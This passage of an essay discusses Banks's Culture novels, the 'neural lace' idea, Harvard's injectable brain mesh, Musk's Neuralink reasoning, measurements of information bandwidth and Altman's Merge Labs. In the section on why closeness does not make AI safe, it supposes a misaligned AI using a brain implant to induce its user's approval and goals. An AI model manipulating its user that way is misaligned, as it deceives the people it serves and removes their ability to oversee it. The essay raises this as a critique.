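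Fetlińska argues that the machines bother with people at all because they have emotions. In her best example, a short story, an intelligent spacesuit says "sentiment" made it carry its dead owner for 34 days, although it would have travelled faster without him.

The novels assume that someone has made the machines friendly, which is reasonable in fiction, but they do not explain how. Banks's essay addresses one kind of disaster, in which a machine fills the universe with copies of itself. He thought any self-respecting AI would find this boring, but that argument applies only to an AI that already has the curiosity Banks gave his Minds. A machine with a simpler goal might keep copying itself. Banks allowed that such accidents happen in his galaxy, and he expected the cleverer machines to deal with them.

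Of the four responses to superintelligence, the Culture chose to make its machines safe and accept a lower place. It has also tried merging, but more or less as a fashion. Banks wrote that the Culture goes through long phases of "extensive human-machine interfacing". By the time of the stories, he wrote, people have returned, probably temporarily, to something more "classical", though a few still have their personalities copied into AIs when they die. Nobody seems to think the machines endanger people who don't merge with them.

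### Free citizens or well-kept pets

Asked in Time's *Iain Banks* whether the Culture was a utopia and whether he would live there, Banks answered "Good grief yes, to both!" He also told CNN that it was "my secular heaven", according to a 2008 blog post, *Would you like to live in the Culture?* He told Roberts that people in the Culture command their technology, because nobody has to work and so nobody feels that machines control them.

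The essay partly supports this view. Nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Anyone can leave, though they lose access to its technology and its diplomats watch them. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. Having a vote on going to war is one way in which the Culture's people differ from pets.

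The case for calling the Culture's humans pets also begins with Banks, who wrote that they are unnecessary for running a starship and have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a forum post, goes further, calling them "closer to pets than independent agents". Humans do work as secret agents in the novels, but the post calls this a sham because the Minds could build avatars that would do the job better. In *Consider Phlebas*, Horza, who fights for the other side, tells a Culture agent that her people are ruled by their machines and are an evolutionary dead end. Banks told Roberts that he had worked hard in that book to present the opposite view to his own.

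Both descriptions are fairly accurate. A Culture citizen has almost complete freedom in private life and very little influence on what the civilisation does. How bad that is depends on how much the person cares about having influence. Most people today also have little influence on what their civilisation does, but they are not relying on a much more intelligent species to stay kind. Molly, who in Kurzweil's dialogue did not want to be a machine's revered pet, would probably object to the Culture too, even if she had a lace.

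### The mesh in the mouse's brain

In 2015 the chemist Charles Lieber and his group at Harvard presented a mesh of electronics that they could inject into the brain, and it looked a good deal like Banks's invention. In *Syringe-injectable electronics*, Liu, Fu and colleagues describe a net of polymer and metal threads, each less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, that is mostly empty space.

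The difficult part was getting a wide net through a narrow needle without breaking it. The researchers set the cross-threads at 45 degrees, which made the net easy to bend across its width but stiffer along its length, so it rolled up smoothly inside the needle. A net 1.5 centimetres wide passed through an opening 33 times narrower, while one with cross-threads at right angles jammed. The researchers pulled the needle back as they injected so that the net stretched out in the tissue. They left its connecting pads outside to attach to a cable.

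Liu and colleagues injected the mesh into two parts of the brain in live mice and examined the tissue five weeks later. In a cavity of the brain, the mesh had spread out to reach both sides, and cells had moved along it. In the hippocampus, where the tissue is dense, it had hardly opened. There were fewer cells at the centre of the injection, but healthy neurons lay close to the threads, and the researchers found little or no sign of the scarring that stiffer probes cause. They credited this mainly to the mesh's flexibility, since it was at least ten thousand times less stiff than earlier implants. In anaesthetised mice, all 16 electrodes picked up brain waves, and the researchers could also detect single neurons firing.

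Reuell, writing for Harvard, compared the mesh to an idea from a science-fiction novel. Lieber told Scientific American (*Injectable Brain Implants Talk to Single Neurons*) that his group wanted to "blur the distinction" between electronics and "the computer inside our heads". In August 2016, Nautilus ran an image labelled as a mouse neural lace above *Will This "Neural Lace" Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?*, an article about Musk and Banks. Scientists also used the name. The paper *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* has a section on the mesh headed "Injectable 'Neural Lace'", and reports that later versions stayed in brain tissue for at least a year without a chronic immune response.

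The name fits the device's shape much better than its function. Lieber's mesh does not grow, it needed a cable, and in the 2015 recordings it recorded at 16 points and sent no signals back to the brain. The resemblance is not evidence that his group got the idea from Banks. Liu and colleagues present the mesh as the next step in their own work on flexible electronics.

### Musk takes up the name

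Musk used the term "neural lace" at the Code Conference in California in June 2016. He said he did not love the idea of being a house cat, and that the best solution might be "to add an AI layer" to the brain, which would work with the rest of a person as the cortex works with the older limbic system. SwissCognitive (2017) quotes him as saying that a neural lace would be important and that he knew of no company working on it seriously. ScienceAlert reports that he also raised the subject on Twitter. He already had an argument about bandwidth, and the South China Morning Post quotes him asking for a "high-bandwidth neural interface with your digital self".

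In BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*, Musk says that somebody has to build a neural lace, and that if nobody else does, "I think I should probably do it". News of his company Neuralink came out in March 2017, and Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan* connected it with his conference remarks.

Musk almost certainly took the term from Banks. He has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", as Boucher and McAvan (2026) note in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. He has also recommended *Excession*, named his family office after it, and named SpaceX craft after things in the Culture books, so he would know the term from the novel. SwissCognitive and Nautilus both mention Banks, but in the reporters' words rather than Musk's,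 so those reports do not settle the question.

It is less clear whether Lieber's mesh influenced him. Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that he described an injectable link. That sounds like the mesh, which was published a year earlier, but it could be a coincidence.

Musk's reason for wanting a lace does not come from the novels. Hawking had made a similar case for a brain link in 2001, and Kurzweil had hoped to make the connection with nanobots. Nearly everyone in the Culture has a lace, but Banks still described them as partly pets, so if Musk's aim is to avoid becoming a house cat, Banks's version of the lace would not achieve it.

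### Science fiction as a plan

Musk is one of several technology leaders who admire these books. Boucher and McAvan also list Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". Boucher and McAvan think such readers miss the novels' irony and their ambivalence about a society in which superintelligent machines manipulate others for good ends. In their view, these readers can then use the novels to justify a great deal of harm on the way to utopia.

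They quote a blunter version of the complaint from the novelist Charles Stross, who thinks Silicon Valley's billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. He illustrates it with a joke about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus, an invention from a novel that warned people not to build it.

The joke does not fit Banks very well, because he wanted to live in the Culture and did not write it as a warning. He told Roberts that AI was inevitable, barring catastrophes, and that people might muddle their way into utopia, possibly by inventing AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". Hassabis's view of the books is closer to this than Stross's joke is. Boucher and McAvan partly answer the complaint themselves. They suggest that the novels supply ready-made language for plans the industry has for other reasons, and do not think technology leaders are simply trying to turn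 fiction into fact. This seems right about Musk, who was worried about AI anyway and found a good name for a brain implant in Banks's novels.

The more serious criticism is that these readers are selective. Banks described the Culture to Roberts as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said he pretty much despised American libertarianism. He did not think the Culture's technology would make people free under an economic system that forced them to work. Musk also leaves out the Minds' good character, which keeps the Culture's people safe.

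## Elon Musk's case for Neuralink and Sam Altman's for "the merge"

The humans in Banks's novels can rely on machines that like them. Musk did not think real people could count on that, and in 2017 he explained his proposed response to the writer Tim Urban, who quotes him at length in the Wait But Why post *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*.

### The argument Musk gave in 2017

Musk thought AI was "obviously going to surpass human intelligence by a lot". In 2015 he told Urban that people shouldn't build AI that surpassed human intelligence. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way.

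Musk feared that a small group might monopolise AI, or that AI might escape human control. To prevent a monopoly, he wanted to spread the power around. He said it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. He and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI partly for this reason, and at that time it planned to publish its discoveries so that no single laboratory could get far ahead.

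Neuralink was Musk's answer to the second danger, and to some extent the first. He argued that the more separate and "other" an AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people. How separate it stays depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. People using a phone type slowly with two thumbs, so the AI will "go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to". A fast enough interface would make the AI a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and urges, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. Urban explained that hungry people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and that someone whose AI layer solved a problem would likewise say "I got it".

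Musk argued that everyone who wanted this layer could have one, and that billions of people, joined to AIs, would decide the future together. But the interface had to arrive before superintelligence got too far ahead. Otherwise people would be useless or "like a pet", such as a house cat. He added that becoming a house cat would be a good outcome, implying that worse ones were possible.

Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than the person connected to it. Musk agreed that an interface would not solve all the problems, but he called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. An interface could be directionally correct and still fall far short, so a lot depends on how much it would help.

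### What Musk borrowed and what he added

When Urban asked why he had not gone into genetics, Musk said "Genetics is just too slow", because a person takes twenty years to grow up. Kurzweil had made the same complaint in his 2001 reply to Hawking. There is no record that Musk knew of that exchange, and most people who compare children with computers will think of the same point. Musk's comparison of humans to house cats also resembles Butler's comparison of them to horses and dogs, but the resemblance doesn't show that Musk drew on Butler.

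A more important similarity is that Musk and Kurzweil both describe AI as part of us. Musk said that you don't hand work over to the AI layer, because "it's you". Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Both hope that this means we won't need a separate way to make AI safe. There is no evidence that Musk took this idea from Kurzweil.

Musk's documented links are with Banks and Nick Bostrom. According to Boucher and McAvan, Altman has also named Banks as favourite reading. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, but he could not have got the idea of using brain interfaces to keep up with AI from Bostrom, who argued against it.

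Hawking had already called the brain link urgent, but Musk treated it as a race and started Neuralink to win it. Licklider and Vinge had both discussed how slowly people communicate with computers, and Musk argued that this speed would determine whether an AI turns on us.

He also argued that distributing the technology widely would be a safeguard, because billions of enhanced people would keep each other in check. This works only if the others can stop a dangerous person before he does much damage, and a virus, for example, is often easier to release than to contain. Urban also described the AI layer as a customised system in the cloud. Whoever ran the servers would control part of everyone's mind, which seems much like the monopoly Musk wanted to prevent.

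### How much people have to send

Someone typing 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, types 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist sends about 10 bits per second. Someone typing with two thumbs at 40 words a minute sends about 3 bits per second. Musk was right that these rates are very slow for a computer.

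But people may not have much more to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated how fast people process information in many kinds of task, and the results clustered around 10 bits per second. For example, a champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold takes in about 65 bits in five or six seconds. The senses collect roughly a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of it.

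Zheng and Meister link this slowness to the way people follow one train of thought at a time. The first brains steered animals towards food and away from predators, which meant choosing one path at a time, and human thought may still work like that. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through Neuralink's electrodes, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

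Bostrom had already made a related objection about signals going into the brain in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the brain has a great deal of dedicated tissue to interpret them. Extra data would not make people think much faster unless the parts that interpret it improved too. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, and an artificial version of the whole brain would be artificial general intelligence. Bostrom also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of brain implants from devices outside the body, without the risk of bleeding or infection.

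The best reply is that Musk wants more than a faster way to type. The cortex and the limbic system exchange many signals that never reach awareness, and he wanted the AI layer to work similarly. He gave Urban the example of a bouquet, which a person can picture clearly but would need many words to describe. An interface that could read the picture directly might convey far more than speech does. The 10 bits per second figure does not rule this out, because it measures what people do, not everything that happens in their heads.

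This reply is hard to reconcile with another of Musk's claims. When Urban asked whether other people could read his thoughts, Musk said they could not, because "you would have to will it". If people have to will each transmission, they still make choices at the old speed, although each choice might send a whole picture. If the AI reads signals that nobody chose to send, the channel can be much faster, but the person doesn't direct what goes through it. The extra bandwidth would then mainly help the AI learn about people, rather than help people control it.

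### Why closeness does not make an AI safe

Even a very fast interface would not determine whether the person's goals or the AI's prevail. A misaligned AI that seeks its user's approval for everything it does can only argue and flatter through a screen, but it might produce the feeling of approval directly through an implant that can write to the brain. The user would then sincerely share the AI's goals, and the two would be as closely integrated as Musk wants.

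Musk told Urban that an AI linked to the will of a large number of people would produce outcomes they desired. That is true only if their will shapes the AI without being shaped by it. Urban worried that hackers might use an implant to change someone's vote without the victim knowing. A superintelligence inside the system would be much better at this than human hackers.

The comparison with the limbic system does not help much either. The cortex and the limbic system sometimes conflict, as when a person diets, but they mostly work together because they evolved in one body and die together. The fast connection between them did not give them their common interests. An AI in the cloud, by contrast, could easily outlive its user.

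A defender could answer that engineers might train the AI layer on its user's reactions until it had no separate aims. An AI that could sense a person's unease might learn human values better than one that relies on typed feedback. But then the safety would come from the training, and engineers would also need to make that training work for AIs not connected to a brain. The interface would be a possible tool for making AI safe, which is a useful role but a much smaller one than Musk gave it.

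### Neuralink at the end of 2026

In 2017 Musk thought people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and how well it worked for people with disabilities.

The first person to receive a Neuralink implant was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation on 28 January 2024, when a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Two years later, Neuralink had 21 participants, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). They used the implants to control computers, phones and robotic limbs, and one man used a robot to feed himself.

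Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that by late November 2026 the company had more than 30 participants and had received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study meant to support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant is still investigational and that success in the trial would not automatically put it on the market. With about a year left, Musk's forecast looks almost certain to be wrong.

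The implants have become faster and easier to use. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second, which it says is faster than most able-bodied people can manage. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that participants had used the implants for more than 50,000 hours. Neuralink trained an AI model on recordings from this use, and some participants now spend 10 minutes a week on calibration instead of 10 minutes a day.

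Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. After the second Neuralink operation, Musk predicted that the company would beat the world record by orders of magnitude. Paradromics, a rival company, claims to have done something similar already. Its *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits per second, but this is the rate the device can carry and doesn't show that anyone can make decisions that fast.

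| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Stanford volunteers with implants, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Two thumbs at 40 words a minute | about 3 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse (Tesla North) | 8 to 10 |
| Typist at 120 words a minute | about 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record, October 2026 | 11.32 |
| Paradromics' device, by its own tests | over 200 |
| Eye to brain (Bostrom's figure) | nearly 10 million |

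These numbers measure somewhat different things. Picking one square from a grid of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so Neuralink's record would amount to slightly more than one correct click a second. Choosing a letter from 30 keys takes about 5 bits, so the same rate would give under 30 words a minute without predictive text. This is very valuable for someone who cannot move, but it gives a healthy person with a keyboard little reason to have brain surgery. Neuralink has roughly matched the speed at which people already use computers, but Musk's argument depends on far exceeding it.

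### How Musk puts the case now

Musk still talks about enhancement. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* (2026) reports that he promised a more capable implant later that year and said that implants would at some point augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

Musk has become less confident that humans will stay in charge. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces one of his favourite images to a Twitter post of 3 August 2014, in which he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 2 April 2025, he posted that humanity increasingly appeared to be one. By October 2026 he was treating this role as a possible success. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological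 Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he said humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about safety.

Two months later Musk told Tablet magazine that he was still on the human side. A Chinese translation of extracts from the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), includes his account of falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for favouring people over machines. Musk now expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and says that even trillions of humans could not compete. He wants people to remain as a safety backstop, because nobody knows how robust digital minds are and humans are at least hardy on Earth. He says this would hold even if technology greatly increased human intelligence.

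This is closer to Butler's hope that machines would need people than to the plan of 2017. It has the same weakness as Butler's hope, because sufficiently robust machines would not need a backstop. Musk told Tablet that the future he likes best is the one in Banks's Culture novels. He also wants to instil values such as freedom of thought and speech in AI. In these extracts he puts his hopes mostly in machines with good values, and his goal now seems to be for machines to treat people well, as a kind owner treats a house cat.

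### Altman's version

In his short 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman, who now runs OpenAI, argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so people and AI should become "one team". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", and organism.earth quotes Musk saying almost the same. Without a merge, Altman wrote, humans might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. Musk had used that phrase three years earlier and the two had founded OpenAI together, so Altman may well have got it from him, though he does not say so. Altman defines merging very broadly, to include both electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. But friends can still be rivals, and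 obeying a phone does not make someone part of a team with it, so the merging that Altman says has started is much weaker than the kind that would prevent a conflict between species.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explains that the company wants to read brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, while today's electrodes reach a few millimetres. Engineered proteins would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might stay outside the head. Most of this technology is not yet ready for doctors to use, and the company has not explained how the proteins would get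 into the brain. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

OpenAI's stated reasons for investing were quite different from those in Altman's essay. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that computing advances whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain interfaces will give anyone a natural way to use AI. It does not mention a conflict between species or the danger of being surpassed. Blania's reason is also mostly positive. He told Core Memory that such a device would make AGI meaningful to people by widening their experience. These are sensible reasons to build a product, and they would apply even if AI posed no danger. The announcement also says that AI will interpret the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". People would then depend on an AI to work out what they meant, which is strange if the purpose is to protect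 them from AI.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, doubts that most people would get to merge. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on, and argues that billionaires who already have gated communities and bunkers would never let the masses join them. Torres notes that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain to the cloud. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and could share memories at will, so Torres thinks they would merge into a hive mind and form a new species, "digital posthumans".

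A defender would argue that companies usually make more money by selling to everyone. Mikhail Shapiro, another founder of Merge Labs, says the aim is a device that as many people as possible can use, and Kurzweil's point about falling prices also applies. This is a decent answer on price, but it leaves open who would own the computers.

On the second point, a defender can fairly reply that a person with an ultrasound device still has their own body and mind, so Torres's objection applies to uploading and not to the device. But Altman used "the merge" for chatbots, electrodes and uploads alike, and the milder forms leave people far behind a superintelligence. If only uploading lets people keep up, and the result is a new species, then the merge replaces humanity, which is what Altman wanted it to prevent.
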